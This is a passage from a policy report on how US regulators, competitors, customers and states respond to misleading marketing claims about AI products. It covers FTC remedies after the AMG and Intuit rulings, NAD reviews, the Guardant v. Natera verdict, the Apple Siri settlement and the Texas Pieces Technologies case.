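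Size alone does not seem to deter the FTC. It got $2.5 billion from Amazon in 2025 over Prime subscriptions, and Mufarrige (2026), who runs its Bureau of Consumer Protection, named Ticketmaster, Uber and LA Fitness in *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium* as companies it was taking to court. Cases like the one against Amazon involve charges that customers can find on a bank statement. A subscriber who finds a chatbot worse than its benchmark scores suggested would have trouble saying how much she had lost. Large developers also have lawyers who read their launch posts before publication, so their claims may be harder to challenge.

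### The FTC's case for its record

Ferguson told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency was helping the AI market grow "by targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception", as Fleischaker reports. A good deal of evidence supports him. His FTC finished cases that Lina Khan's had begun, and the votes the agency announced on the capability cases were unanimous under both chairs. In several of the schemes, a court froze the business and appointed a receiver early, which stopped new customers from losing money while the case continued.

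The FTC's choice of targets is also defensible. Ascend's customers each paid tens of thousands of dollars, which some borrowed on credit cards, whereas someone who buys a disappointing chatbot usually loses $20 and can cancel. If the FTC has staff for only a handful of AI cases a year, starting with Ascend is reasonable.

The claim that enforcement has intensified has weaker support. The FTC announced eight of the cases in the table between September 2024 and March 2025, three of them in one batch. By DLA Piper's count, it then filed three from April 2025 to early February 2026, and the Cox case followed in May. Fleischaker's figure of more than a dozen cases in 2025 is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's count of thirteen since the start of 2024, unless she includes settlements of older cases.

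The agency plans no new rules to address the claims it has left alone. Mufarrige said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

### What outside tests have found

Whether thirteen cases are enough depends on how common misleading claims are. In December 2025 Ferguson said that the FTC had found AI companies' claims "not infrequently" to be "wildly inaccurate", though the agency mostly looks at companies it already suspects. Some researchers have directly compared AI companies' marketing with their products' performance.

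The best-known test, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), put just over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general model without access to the publishers' libraries.

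Read literally, LexisNexis's phrase promised only that its links lead to real documents, and a real case may not support the answer that cites it. A hurried lawyer could easily take the phrase to mean that the answers are reliable. That reading would count under the net impression test, although lawyers are a trained audience with a professional duty to check citations. The researchers wrote many of their questions to be difficult, including some with a false premise, so the error rate in ordinary use could be lower. The claim "fewer hallucinations than GPT-4" would have been well supported. The FTC has announced no case against either publisher.

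In a systematic review for *JAMA Network Open*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the marketing of 119 medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between November 2021 and March 2022 with the FDA's public summaries of those clearances. They looked especially for devices advertised as using AI that the FDA had not cleared as AI devices. They judged 15 devices (12.6%) to be discrepant and another 8 to be borderline.

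Five months of clearances in one industry included more discrepant devices than the number of AI cases the FTC has brought in over two years. The comparison is rough. A device may contain the AI its maker advertises even if the FDA's summary does not mention it, and the FDA also regulates how companies market devices. Treating the 119 devices as a random sample of similar devices gives a standard error of √(0.126 × 0.874/119), or about 3 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 19%. The researchers also did not test whether any device worked.

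*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested one such claim, about software from the medical records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. At the Michigan hospitals in the study, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for chance. The model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. That is fair advice, but the condition should appear alongside the accuracy figures.

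Newer results are more favorable to AI legal research tools. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three specialist tools with ChatGPT, and all four scored within a few points of one another and above a group of lawyers. The study did not include LexisNexis's or Thomson Reuters' tools, so it cannot show whether those have improved. It also did not check any company's advertising.

None of these studies measures how common misleading AI claims are. Researchers tend to pick bold claims about important products, which probably makes their samples worse than average. On the other hand, medical devices and legal databases come from established companies with a reputation to lose, and an unknown app with an invented accuracy figure would never attract a study. Researchers also cannot see what evidence a company held when it published a claim, so they can sometimes show that a claim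 is false but cannot count the claims that merely lack support.

The FTC could estimate how many unsupported AI claims it is missing. It can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything, as it did with companion chatbots. If it picked 100 AI products at random and asked each seller for the evidence behind its main claim, the result would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. This would revive the agency's abandoned substantiation rounds on a small scale.

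## Limits on the FTC's power to punish and deter

If the FTC discovers that the invented transcription company has no test behind its "97% accurate" claim, the company will have to stop making the claim. It will probably not pay a fine, because Section 5 carries no civil penalty for a first breach, and its customers may not get refunds. The FTC could ask a federal judge to order refunds in such cases until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021. In March 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the slower route that remained.

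### How the FTC lost court-ordered refunds

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, which is an order to stop. The section doesn't mention money. But the FTC told Congress that, from the 1980s, seven of the twelve federal appeals courts read it as allowing refunds, and that cases under it returned $11.2 billion to consumers in five years.

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday lender challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the lender. The Court reasoned that injunctions address future conduct, so the FTC's power to seek them does not include refunds for past conduct. It also reasoned that Congress had set conditions on refunds in a separate provision, Section 19, and that those conditions would be pointless if the FTC could skip them.

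Section 19 lets the FTC sue for refunds immediately if a company broke a specific FTC rule. If the company broke only the general ban on deception, the FTC must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative process and then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The founder of the transcription company, who sincerely believed the 97% figure, could therefore lose the administrative case without owing customers any money.

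Supporters of a change in the law say the ruling's effect has been drastic. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers* compares the $11.2 billion with $2 billion in the five years after the ruling. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the earlier total is hard to explain without the more than $9.5 billion that Volkswagen had repaid to buyers of its "clean diesel" cars by 2020. Without that money, the two periods would look similar.

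The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, gives a much higher recent figure in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Lauds Success at FTC, Calls for Consent Decree Reform*, crediting the agency with returning $3.2 billion in a single year. Most of that is probably the Amazon settlement over Prime subscriptions. According to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, $1 billion of the settlement is a penalty that goes to the Treasury, and the other $1.5 billion will reach customers over several years. The agency sent consumers nearly $318 million directly in the year before the budget request.

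### Intuit v. FTC

Intuit advertised a free edition of its tax software, TurboTax, that most American taxpayers could not use because their returns were not "simple". The FTC sued in federal court in March 2022, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Holds Deceptive Advertising Claims Must Be Adjudicated in Federal Court* (2026) recounts. When the judge refused a preliminary injunction, the agency dropped the suit, brought the case before its own administrative law judge, and won. In January 2024 the commissioners barred Intuit for 20 years from advertising any product as free unless it met detailed conditions.

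On 20 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the FTC's order against Intuit. In an opinion by Judge Edith Jones, *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the court held that the Constitution does not let the FTC decide deceptive advertising cases itself.

The argument depends on an old distinction between private and public rights. Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power to federal courts, so those courts must decide disputes over "private rights", meaning the kinds of claim that English and early American courts heard. Agencies may decide some disputes over "public rights", such as immigration, customs and patents. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court treated securities fraud as a matter of private rights because it closely resembles ordinary fraud.

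Jones found the same resemblance in deceptive advertising. Section 5 targets the same conduct as the old lawsuits for deceit, uses similar principles and takes its terms from them. The FTC answered that it need not prove intent or harm, as a plaintiff suing for fraud must. Jones replied that the Supreme Court had noticed similar differences in *Jarkesy* and had not found them decisive. The FTC also compared its work to workplace safety enforcement, which the Supreme Court had let an agency decide in 1977. Jones thought a blanket ban on deception was nothing like detailed rules on how to shore up a trench. She also rejected an argument based on the FTC's 110 years of judging such cases, saying that long practice cannot turn a private right into a public one.

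The weakest step in Jones's reasoning is extending *Jarkesy* from fines to orders. The Supreme Court called the remedy the "most important" factor in *Jarkesy*, where it was a civil penalty, but the order against Intuit imposed no penalty. Jones addressed this by noting that Article III covers cases in equity, where judges issue injunctions, as well as cases at law.

Jones's reasoning also fits some AI cases poorly. She treated a false statement as the core of both fraud and deceptive advertising, but the FTC often alleges only that a company had no evidence for a claim, and the claim itself may be true. The 1972 Pfizer opinion treated unsupported claims as unfair, and Jones expressly left other unfair practices undecided, so the FTC could try to bring substantiation cases in-house as unfairness cases. A company would answer that an unsupported claim falsely implies support, and that the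 old law of fraud also covered statements made without knowing whether they were true. No court has settled the question.

### Where the ruling binds

Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) notes that the ruling binds only within the Fifth Circuit and covers only deceptive advertising. The ruling's practical reach is wider because the FTC Act lets a company challenge an order in any circuit where it used the disputed practice or does business. Intuit, which is based in California, chose the Fifth Circuit, and a chatbot developer with customers in Houston could do the same. The FTC now has to expect any contested order against a national advertiser to end up there.

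The government let the decision stand. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 9 June, the Department of Justice (2026) explained that the ruling largely followed *Jarkesy*, was narrow, and left the FTC free to sue in federal court. It also said the parties had not fully developed the arguments about penalties and orders. The letter gave the deadline for a Supreme Court petition as 18 June, exactly 90 days after the ruling. Evidently nobody had made a timely request for rehearing, which would have restarted the 90-day period.

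No other appeals court is known to have ruled on the same question since *Jarkesy*. A federal trial judge in Washington rejected a similar argument from Meta in 2024, before the Supreme Court decided *Jarkesy*. Appeals courts have split over how to apply that decision to other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). The Third and Fourth Circuits let agencies impose fines over hazardous cargo and nursing home safety, but the Third Circuit also stopped the Labor Department from fining a farm over what was in effect a broken contract.

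The Supreme Court heard the farm's case, *Sun Valley*, on 10 November 2026, and the justices seemed divided (Totenberg and Hopz, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine*, 2026). A broad win for the government would give the FTC a reason to test *Intuit* in another circuit. In June the Court had already let the FCC issue fines without a jury, because nobody has to pay until the government wins a full trial (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026). That decision doesn't help the FTC directly, because the FTC's cease-and-desist orders bind a company without such a trial.

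*Intuit* matters most in settlement negotiations. Jones distinguished several older cases because the parties had consented to the agency's process, so orders that companies accept in a settlement, such as Workado's, look safe. But if a company refuses to settle, the FTC must now prove its case to a federal judge by a preponderance of the evidence. A company that loses will usually face nothing worse than an injunction. Jones also told the FTC to explain why Intuit still needed an order years after its ads had stopped, so a company may avoid even an injunction by deleting the claim, and AI companies already replace their launch claims every few months.

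### Routes that still lead to money

Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) says the decision fundamentally disrupts the FTC's methods in that circuit. The agency can still get money in several ways, but most of them work much better for some kinds of AI cases than for others.

The most useful way around these limits is to show that the company broke a specific rule. The Business Opportunity Rule requires people who sell money-making ventures to have written evidence for their earnings claims and to give buyers a disclosure document at least seven days before they sign or pay. The FTC can take a violator straight to court for refunds, and for civil penalties if the violator knew or should have known about the rule. It used this rule against Ascend and Air AI, among others. This explains why the income schemes faced judgments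 of millions of dollars while Evolv and IntelliVision did not.

No rule covers accuracy figures or benchmark scores, but the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act might apply to some chatbots sold by subscription. It requires online sellers of automatically renewing plans to disclose "all material terms" and treats a violation like a breach of an FTC rule. In a 2021 case against the cinema subscription service MoviePass, the FTC argued that those terms include how well the service works. MoviePass settled, so no judge ruled on that argument. If courts accept it, a false capability claim for a $20-a-month assistant could carry penalties from the first offense.

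A company that violates an existing FTC order can also face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. Facebook paid nothing when it settled with the FTC over privacy in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. An AI company under an order therefore has good reason to be careful, but these penalties don't deter a company that has never been under one.

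Finally, the FTC can send a notice of penalty offenses, which warns a company that the commissioners have already found a certain practice deceptive in a contested administrative case. If the company receives the notice and knowingly does the same thing, the FTC can seek penalties for a first breach. In October 2021 the FTC sent a notice about money-making claims to more than 1,100 businesses. In April 2023 it sent one about unsupported product claims to almost 700, chosen because they marketed products such as over-the-counter drugs and dietary supplements.

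The statute does not stop the FTC from mailing the 2023 notice to AI developers. Doing so would cost little and give them a reason to check their substantiation files, the dated records of the tests behind each claim. A developer could still argue in court that a finding about a sunburn lotion has little bearing on a language model. New findings may also become rare, since a settlement does not count as one and *Intuit* makes it risky to contest a case in-house.

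These routes favor cases against get-rich schemes. An FTC lawyer who spends a year on an income scheme can freeze bank accounts and get some money back for the victims, while a year spent on a misleading accuracy score will probably produce only a promise not to do it again. But refunds can't be the whole reason the FTC pursues income schemes. Until 2021 it could get refunds in any kind of case, and it was pursuing income schemes long before then.

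### Staff and independence

The FTC employed 1,221 people in May 2025. Congress gave it $383.6 million for 2026, about 10% less than the year before and enough for about 1,100 employees. The FTC has asked for 1,183 posts in 2027, including 583 in consumer protection. Those 583 people would also handle robocalls, children's privacy and a new law on removing intimate images. The request doesn't mention misleading AI claims where it describes its consumer protection priorities.

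The agency's leaders also want a limited role. At a Senate hearing on 15 April 2026, Ferguson said the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (full exchange in Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). At the same hearing, Cruz complained about orders that bind companies for decades and called for reform. The FTC reversed its position on Rytr after the White House instructed it to review past orders, so a company negotiating a 20-year order today has some reason to hope that the order will end early.

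The president now has direct power over the commissioners. Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three, overturning a precedent that had protected commissioners for 91 years (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

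Ferguson said at the April hearing that the White House had not told him which cases to bring or drop, though he had discussed policy questions with its advisers. The ruling makes enforcement harder to predict and could lead to more AI cases or fewer, depending on the president. The only two commissioners now in office are Republicans, so neither is likely to publish a dissent when the agency treats a company leniently.

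### When a false claim pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in 1968. Suppose a false claim brings a seller an extra profit *G*, the chance of a case is *p*, and a case would cost the seller *L*. A seller who cares only about money will make the claim if *G* is greater than *pL*, so *L* must exceed *G*/*p* to deter the seller.

If the claim earns $1 million and the chance of a case is 5%, the loss must exceed $1,000,000/0.05, or $20 million. The table assumes that a case also costs the seller $300,000 in legal fees.

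| What a case costs the seller | Total loss | Expected loss at 5% | Expected profit from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to stop, plus legal fees | $300,000 | $15,000 | $985,000 |
| Full refund of the gain, plus legal fees | $1.3 million | $65,000 | $935,000 |
| Refund, legal fees and a $20 million penalty | $21.3 million | $1,065,000 | −$65,000 |

Refunds matter a great deal to customers but do little to deter false claims. A seller who has to return everything still comes out ahead on average unless the chance of a case is above about 77%.

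Where penalties apply, they could reach the required level fairly easily. At $53,088 each, 377 violations would come to just over $20 million, and the FTC could count each deceived customer as a violation. A judge would probably award less, since the law requires courts to consider the seller's ability to pay.

The 5% chance of an FTC case is invented, and it is probably too high. If the FTC has brought roughly thirteen AI cases since the start of 2024, a 5% chance would mean that only about 260 sellers had made misleading claims about AI in that time. The real number is likely much higher. Other enforcers add to the risk, but delay weakens deterrence because the seller has the money years before a judgment. Some sellers, like Air AI's owners, also say they cannot pay large sums, so a ban from their line of business may hurt them more.

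The arithmetic leaves out reputational damage, which many lawyers think deters companies more than fines do. If an FTC announcement lowers the value of a $1 billion company by 2%, the company loses $20 million even if it pays nothing. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1981 that companies lost significant market value when the FTC accused them of false advertising. Cruz complained that businesses often settle rather than risk the reputational harm of a public fight.

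Intuit's conduct is evidence that an order can hurt a company even when it requires no payment. Intuit spent four years fighting such an order, which suggests that it expected 20 years of restrictions on the word "free" to cost more than its legal fees. An order requiring evidence for every accuracy claim would probably hurt an AI company too, particularly if its rivals were not bound by a similar one.

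This argument is convincing for large developers, whose corporate customers ask about legal trouble before signing a contract. It is much weaker for a small seller that, like FBA Machine, can change its name when customers complain. The risk to a company's reputation also deters it only if someone brings a case.

### The request to Congress

Ferguson thinks the Supreme Court read Section 13(b) correctly in *AMG* and wants Congress to change the text. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls the lost refund power "one of the most powerful anti-fraud tools available". For now, the agency sometimes relies on a state to recover money under state law. In a joint case with Maryland against a car dealership group, more than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds, which the state will help administer.

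After the April hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, reintroduced a bill to restore the power, numbered S. 4311 in Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. It would also let the FTC sue over conduct that has already stopped, which would help with AI claims that disappear when the next model comes out. Three House members reintroduced a similar bill in August, according to MLex Watch's *House members reintroduce consumer protection bill* (2026). On 1 October two Democrats announced a broader bill on the agency's tools and independence, described in Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Castor Introduce Legislation to Modernize FTC and Strengthen Consumer Protections* (2026). After the June ruling, however, a new statute cannot simply restore commissioners' protection from dismissal.

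The House passed a refund bill in July 2021, but the Senate never did. All six senators who announced the 2026 bill sit with the Democrats, despite the support of a Republican chairman. As of early December 2026, no vote on any of the new bills is publicly known, and all of them will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

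## Self-regulation, private lawsuits, states and investors

Other American enforcers have acted on AI claims by companies that the FTC has not pursued. NAD, the advertising industry's review body, has examined claims by Microsoft, Samsung and Apple. Apple has agreed to pay customers $250 million over features it advertised before they were ready. That is more than all the judgments and agreed sums in the FTC cases listed earlier.

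| Enforcer | Who can start a case | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | A competitor, a consumer, a nonprofit group or NAD itself | Very little, because the advertiser has to support its claim | A recommendation, with possible referral to the government |
| Competitors, under the Lanham Act | A business whose sales or reputation the advertisement harmed | A false or misleading claim that matters to buyers and probably hurt the business | An order to stop, damages, the advertiser's profits |
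| Customers, under state law | A buyer, alone or for a class | A misleading claim and, usually, that buyers relied on it and lost money | Damages or refunds |
| State attorneys general | The attorney general | A misleading claim, usually without proof that anyone lost money | Orders, refunds, civil penalties |
| SEC | The agency | A false statement that matters to investors, made at least carelessly | Penalties, return of gains, bans on running public companies |
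| Shareholders | People who bought the shares | A false statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that caused their loss | Damages |

### The advertising industry's review body

After someone challenges a national advertisement, NAD asks the advertiser for its evidence, so the challenger doesn't need to test the product first. The two sides exchange written arguments, and NAD publishes a summary of its decision. NAD aims to decide fast-track cases, which involve a single simple claim, within 20 business days. Standard cases usually take months. The losing side can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, whose panels upheld NAD in full in six of the eight appeals they decided in 2025.

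NAD closed 143 matters in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Competitors brought 106 of them, NAD's own monitoring led to 34, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. NAD ruled on the advertiser's evidence in 92 cases and accepted all of it in six. That low number reflects how competitors choose their targets, since they pay a filing fee and tend to challenge claims that look poorly supported.

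The annual report gives no compliance rate, but its figures suggest roughly 95%. NAD recommended changes in 86 cases, and it referred four matters to the government after checking whether the advertiser had complied. The estimate assumes that both figures cover the same advertisers, which is not quite true, because some of the checks concerned older recommendations and NAD does not recheck every advertisement. NAD referred another eight matters without a compliance check, which it typically does when an advertiser refuses to take part.

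NAD's only threat is to refer a company to the FTC, so its power depends on what the FTC does. Mark Meador, one of the FTC's two commissioners, has written on X that "Industry self-regulation is better for everyone than government regulation." He evidently wants NAD to succeed, but a company that has never been under an FTC order usually risks no fine if the FTC takes up the referral. NAD therefore has the most influence over well-known companies that care about their reputation, while a seller like FBA Machine could ignore its letters.

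In deciding whether to open a case itself, NAD considers whether the advertising plays on fears or misunderstanding, raises a new issue for the industry, fills a gap left by regulators, or makes claims that consumers cannot check. Many AI claims meet all of these criteria, but BBB National Programs counts only four AI monitoring cases in 2025. Its case list appears to contain five: Microsoft's Copilot, Apple Intelligence, a Samsung refrigerator and two baby monitors. Either count is about 3% of the year's matters.

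NAD opened all five of those cases itself. Phone and television companies, by contrast, brought 17 new challenges against one another in the same year. The case list includes no challenge by one major AI developer against another, although these developers publish comparisons with each other's models at almost every launch.

Fear of retaliation is one likely reason. ZenBusiness, which helps people set up companies, challenged its competitor Tailor Brands, and in May 2025 NAD recommended that Tailor Brands change its claims. By October, Tailor Brands had won a similar recommendation against ZenBusiness. An AI developer that challenged a rival's benchmark table could expect the rival to challenge its own table next. But phone companies run the same risk and complain anyway, so fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Their market is nearly saturated, so each new customer usually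 comes from a competitor, and a claim about network coverage may run for years. An AI developer can answer a rival's chart more quickly by publishing a new model and chart.

### Competitors in court

Competitors can get much more from a court than from NAD, but they have to prove much more. Under *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), a business can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act only if the advertisement directly harmed its sales or reputation, so customers can't sue under the statute. Courts generally presume that a literally false claim misled people, but if a claim is only misleading, the competitor usually needs a survey of what buyers took it to mean.

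Courts do not require proof of harm at the start of a lawsuit. In January 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California let ChowNow, which sells online services to restaurants, pursue some of its claims against its competitor Owner.com but dismissed others. ChowNow had adequately alleged its right to sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChowNow's False Advertising Claims Against Rival Move Forward* (2026).

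DoubleVerify, another technology company, has described in more detail how criticism of a product can cause harm. It sells software that is supposed to keep online advertisers from paying for views by bots, and a competitor published a report that the software let bots through. DoubleVerify alleged that its share price fell, that its staff lost time answering the report and that the Wall Street Journal repeated the criticism. It also alleged that at least 62 of the report's 115 screenshots had no apparent connection to its customers. The court allowed most of the case to continue, though with some skepticism, according to Tushnet's *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). An AI developer could describe the damage from a rival's unfair benchmark similarly.

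Guardant, a medical testing company, took its case against Natera to trial and won a very large award. Both companies sell tests that help oncologists look for signs of remaining cancer. Natera sent oncologists advertisements that compared figures for its test, Signatera, with figures for Guardant's test, Reveal. The figures came from two studies that were not comparable, and the advertisements did not explain the differences. One doctor had warned Natera that the comparison was "a bit like comparing apples and pears".

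The jury found that Natera had willfully advertised falsely, and in July 2025 the trial judge upheld the verdict. According to Tushnet's *court upholds nine-figure verdict in false advertising case* (2025), Guardant won $75 million in damages, $175 million in punitive damages under California law and just over $37 million of Natera's profits, or about $287 million in total.

The damages calculation could apply to almost any advertising campaign. Natera had spent $24.8 million on its campaign against Reveal, and Guardant's expert testified that correcting doctors' impressions would take about three times as much advertising. The judge calculated the profits by comparing sales with forecasts. Natera had sold 40% to 60% more than it projected and Guardant about 50% less, so he attributed half of Signatera's sales to the false advertising.

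Natera argued that it was only reporting published science, relying on the *ONY* decision, which protects accurate accounts of research. The judge disagreed because Natera had built its own comparison out of two studies instead of repeating a conclusion from either one. He told the jury that an "apples to oranges" comparison is literally false if it presents non-comparable things as equivalent.

That instruction addresses a common weakness in AI benchmark tables. Developers often copy a rival's score from its launch post and put it beside a score from their own tests, which may have used different tools or settings.

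Proving harm would be harder for an AI developer than it was for Guardant. Guardant and Natera were the only two sellers in their market, so the court presumed that Natera's false advertising had injured Guardant. Guardant also had a survey in which 69.7% of oncologists took the main message of Natera's email to be that Signatera was superior. A customer who leaves one chatbot may go to any of several others, so a developer would have to show how many customers it lost because of one rival's claim.

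Guardant's victory was also slow and expensive. It sued in 2021, failed to get an early order against the advertisements, and had to defeat Natera's claims that Guardant's own advertising was false. The judge then refused to make Natera pay Guardant's $22 million in attorneys' fees. As of December 2026, whether an appeals court has reviewed the award is unconfirmed. If an AI developer spent four years in court over a model comparison, probably nobody would still be using either model by the time it won.

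A dispute between two sellers of AI tools for doctors could have tested some of these questions. OpenEvidence sued Doximity in June 2025, accusing it of trying to get the source code of its assistant. According to Van Alstin, in *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*, OpenEvidence alleged that people had posed as doctors to steal its secrets. OpenEvidence had earlier accused another company, Pathway Medical, of extracting secrets by feeding its model malicious instructions. A judge dismissed that case, and Doximity then bought Pathway for $63 million.

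OpenEvidence sued Doximity over trade secrets, and Doximity denied the accusations and filed its own suit, accusing OpenEvidence of false advertising. By November 2025, two of OpenEvidence's competitors had told the court that it used lawsuits in a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). In October 2026, Hughes reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the two companies had settled both suits, so no jury will decide whether OpenEvidence's advertising was accurate.

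### Apple Intelligence

Apple's customers have had more success than its competitors or the FTC in holding it accountable for an AI claim. In June 2024 Apple announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence and a much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri. The new Siri would use information on the owner's phone to answer questions and carry out tasks in other apps. In a commercial that autumn, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man from a meeting a couple of months earlier, and Siri gave it.

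The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024 without the new Siri. Apple released other Apple Intelligence features in stages between October and the following March. On 7 March 2025 it announced that the new Siri would be late, and it later withdrew the advertising. Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, filed a class action in federal court in California on 19 March.

NAD had been investigating the same marketing and published its findings on 22 April. Apple's web page described several features under the heading "Available Now", including a tool for making custom emoji and a link between Siri and ChatGPT. NAD found that the heading implied that all of these features were available when the iPhone 16 launched, which they were not. Apple had explained the schedule in footnotes and small print, but NAD found these neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim, according to BBB National Programs'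 *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025). By the time NAD published its findings, the phone had been on sale for seven months and Apple had released all of those features.

The new Siri was not among them, but NAD closed that part of its inquiry without a ruling because Apple had already changed its Siri claims and permanently dropped a video called "More Personal Siri". Apple disagreed with NAD's findings on the other features but agreed to follow its recommendations. Google had also made its Gemini launch video harder to find after NAD inquired about it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*.

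Lawyers for the customers suing Apple then quoted NAD's findings in an amended complaint as evidence that Apple had misled buyers. The Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* reports that NAD found that "Available Now" implied the new Siri would be ready at launch. This goes further than NAD's own summary, in which NAD says it did not review the Siri claims. Loeb & Loeb advises companies to involve their litigation lawyers as soon as NAD writes to them. Some companies may respond by dropping a claim before NAD can rule on it.

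The customers had to put a price on their loss, because the phones still worked as phones. Their lawyers commissioned a survey, which estimated that the marketing of the new Siri had added 5.5% to the price buyers were willing to pay. The average phone cost about $1,110 and the case covered about 37 million phones, so the estimated loss was

0.055 × $1,110 × 37,000,000 ≈ $2.26 billion,

or about $61 a phone. A survey like this asks people to choose between imaginary phones, so Apple could have disputed the figure at trial.

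Apple argued that it had told customers from the beginning that features would arrive over time, and that nearly two dozen were already available. It also argued that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri, and that any loss disappears once the company delivers the feature. For this last argument it relied on *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard* (2013), in which a software update had ended a customer's claim.

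The argument that late delivery erases the loss would help many AI companies, which often announce features months before releasing them. It works well when the delay is a few weeks, but it is much weaker for a customer who pays extra for a phone in September 2024 and is still waiting in 2026, because phones wear out and lose value. Some owners will have sold theirs before the feature arrives.

The parties filed their $250 million settlement in court on 5 May 2026. Apple admitted no wrongdoing, and no judge has ruled on the survey or the argument about late delivery. The customers' lawyers told the court that there were "virtually no appellate court opinions involving AI products and services". The settlement gives other companies some indication of the risk, but it sets no legal precedent.

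The judge granted the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. It covers Americans who bought any iPhone 16, an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 15 Pro Max between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 (Daily Voice's *How To File Claims In Apple's $250M Siri Settlement* (2026)). A claims website opened in September, and claims are due by 21 December (AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026)). The judge had not given final approval by early December, and nobody will receive money before 2027.

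Most customers will get nothing because they will not file a claim, but those who do may do rather well. The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it can rise to $95 if few people apply. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that in November the customers' lawyers expected at least $61 unless claims jumped. That happens to equal the estimated loss per phone, although the whole fund is only about 11% of the estimated total loss. At $61 each, $250 million could pay for at most 4.1 million phones, about one in nine of those eligible, and the lawyers' fees will reduce that number.

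A class action like the one over Siri is harder to bring over a chatbot. The phones were expensive, so even a 5.5% premium across 37 million of them was worth a lawyer's time. The same premium on a $20 monthly subscription is $1.10 a month, and free users have paid nothing. Many software contracts also send disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions. The broken promise about Siri was easy to prove because the feature was either on the phone or not, while a buyer who says a model is less accurate than advertised needs tests. Tesla's customers are also suing as a class, and they have a similar advantage over chatbot users because they paid a large separate price for Full Self-Driving.

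### State attorneys general and state AI laws

Most state consumer laws resemble Section 5, but many also let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for a first violation. Texas can ask for up to $10,000 per violation and California for up to $2,500. A state can therefore fine an AI company for a false accuracy figure when the FTC usually cannot.

Local prosecutors can add penalties to a federal case. The FTC and the Los Angeles County District Attorney jointly accused NGL Labs, whose anonymous messaging app was popular with teenagers, of falsely claiming that automated filters removed harmful messages. Under a July 2024 settlement, NGL agreed to pay $4.5 million to the FTC and a $500,000 civil penalty to the county, according to Loeb & Loeb.

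The best-known state case over an AI accuracy figure ended without a penalty. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised that fewer than one in 100,000 of its summaries contained a severe hallucination, meaning a serious invented or incorrect statement. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals.

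In September 2024 Pieces agreed to warn customers about known risks and either to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or to have an independent auditor check it. It denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figures were accurate.

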